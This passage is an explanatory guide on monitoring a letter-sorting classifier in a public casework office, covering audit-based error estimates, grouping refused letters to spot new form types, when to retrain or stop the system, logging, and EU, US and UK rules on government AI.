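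A method from Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, does estimate that rate, by combining a small random audit with a second model's opinion of all the other letters. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat R = d_{\text{rest}} + (e_{\text{audit}} - d_{\text{audit}})$$

Here d_rest is the share of unaudited letters that the second model and the classifier label differently, d_audit is the same share among audited letters, and e_audit is the share of audited letters that clerks find mislabelled. Suppose d_rest is 4%, d_audit is 5% and e_audit is 3%. In the audit, the disagreement rate is 2 points higher than the error rate, so the estimate is 4% − 2% = 2%.

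The monitor raises an alarm when there is enough statistical evidence that the average error rate since launch exceeds the original rate by more than a tolerance the office chose. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, however poor the second model is. But because the monitor uses an average since launch, it is slow to detect a rise in errors after a long period with few. If errors run at 2% for 50 weeks and then jump to 10%, the average after one bad week is still below 2.2%. An office using this method should restart the average regularly, for example after every retraining, and allow for the extra chance of a false alarm from each restart.

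Some monitors need no labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one, D3M, that aims to ignore harmless changes and provably flags harmful ones under certain assumptions about the change and the correct labels. Zhang and colleagues object that the assumptions behind label-free guarantees are hard to validate. A casework office has clerks who can label 300 letters, so it has little reason to rely on label-free monitors.

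### Finding a new type among the refusals

The refused pile is the best place to look for the heating-grant form. Over a week, the system refuses 2,855 letters, including 10 copies of the form, and accepts 47,145, including 15 copies. The form is therefore about 11 times as common in the refused pile.

Clerks may miss a new kind of letter if ten different people open one copy each. Software can help by grouping the week's refused letters, using the same features it uses to compute kNN distances. It links any two letters closer than a chosen distance and lists the groups by size. A clerk then opens three or four letters from each new group and names it. A language model could suggest the name, though the clerk should decide where the letters belong.

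After that, the software should search the accepted letters for the same heading or for close neighbours of the group. This recovers the 15 copies already in the "new claim" queue and lets the office contact people who have been waiting for a grant it doesn't handle. Grouping cannot find a type that the system always accepts. If every copy of a summons scores above the threshold, there are no summonses among the refusals to group, and the office depends on its random audit and on complaints to find them.

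### When to add a label, retrain or stop

The right response depends on what has changed.

| What staff find | What to do at once | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A recurring type that fits no label | Add a rule that recognises its heading and sends it to a clerk | Add a label if the type has a clear destination and enough examples |
| A new version of a familiar form | Refuse every copy | Retrain with labelled copies, then test on old and new versions |
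| A policy change that makes old labels wrong | Stop automatic labels in the affected queue | Relabel old examples before retraining |
| Too many audit errors, with no known cause | Stop automatic labels in the affected queue | Re-sort the letters labelled since the last good audit |
| A scanning or OCR fault | Stop the whole system | Rescan the affected letters and run them again |

If the office retrains the classifier on refused letters, which reviewers have already labelled, it should also include letters from the random audit, because refused letters are unusual by definition. It also has to set the threshold again after retraining. A drop in refusals does not show that retraining worked. The State Department's cable model left far fewer cables undecided after retraining, but only the later check of accepted cables showed how often reviewers agreed with its decisions to declassify.

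An office can realistically stop the classifier only if people can take over. Sorting 10,000 letters by hand at 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours, which is a full day's work for eight clerks. An office that hasn't kept eight people who know the queues will hesitate to stop the classifier even when it should. Being able to stop it for one queue at a time helps a lot.

For each letter, the office should log the date it arrived, the versions of the model and the OCR engine, the threshold, the score, the label or reason for refusal, and any label that a person gave later. If a version turns out to be faulty, staff can use the log to find and re-sort the letters it processed, instead of searching every queue.

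### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to help examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Such a system must record events automatically and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The people who oversee it must be able to override or stop it, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations that use the system must generally keep its logs for at least six months. The Act sets no maximum error rate and does not require a system to abstain.

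Ordinary post sorting may be exempt from these duties, because the Act excludes systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Its introductory text gives the example of a system that "classifies incoming documents into categories". The exemption does not cover profiling, so a tool that searches letters for signs of mental illness or debt is more likely to count as high-risk. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

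In the US, White House memorandum M-25-21 replaced the 2024 guidance on government AI in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" systems and keeps the "principal basis" test, so a tool that only tags pages can still fall outside it. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for these systems, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply unless they grant it a waiver.

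The UK has no equivalent statute, but government policy requires central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. These records follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, as do the DWP records on whitemail and urgent messages. The standard calls for a description of testing, risks and human oversight, but a department can publish a record without accuracy figures, as DWP did for its whitemail tools.
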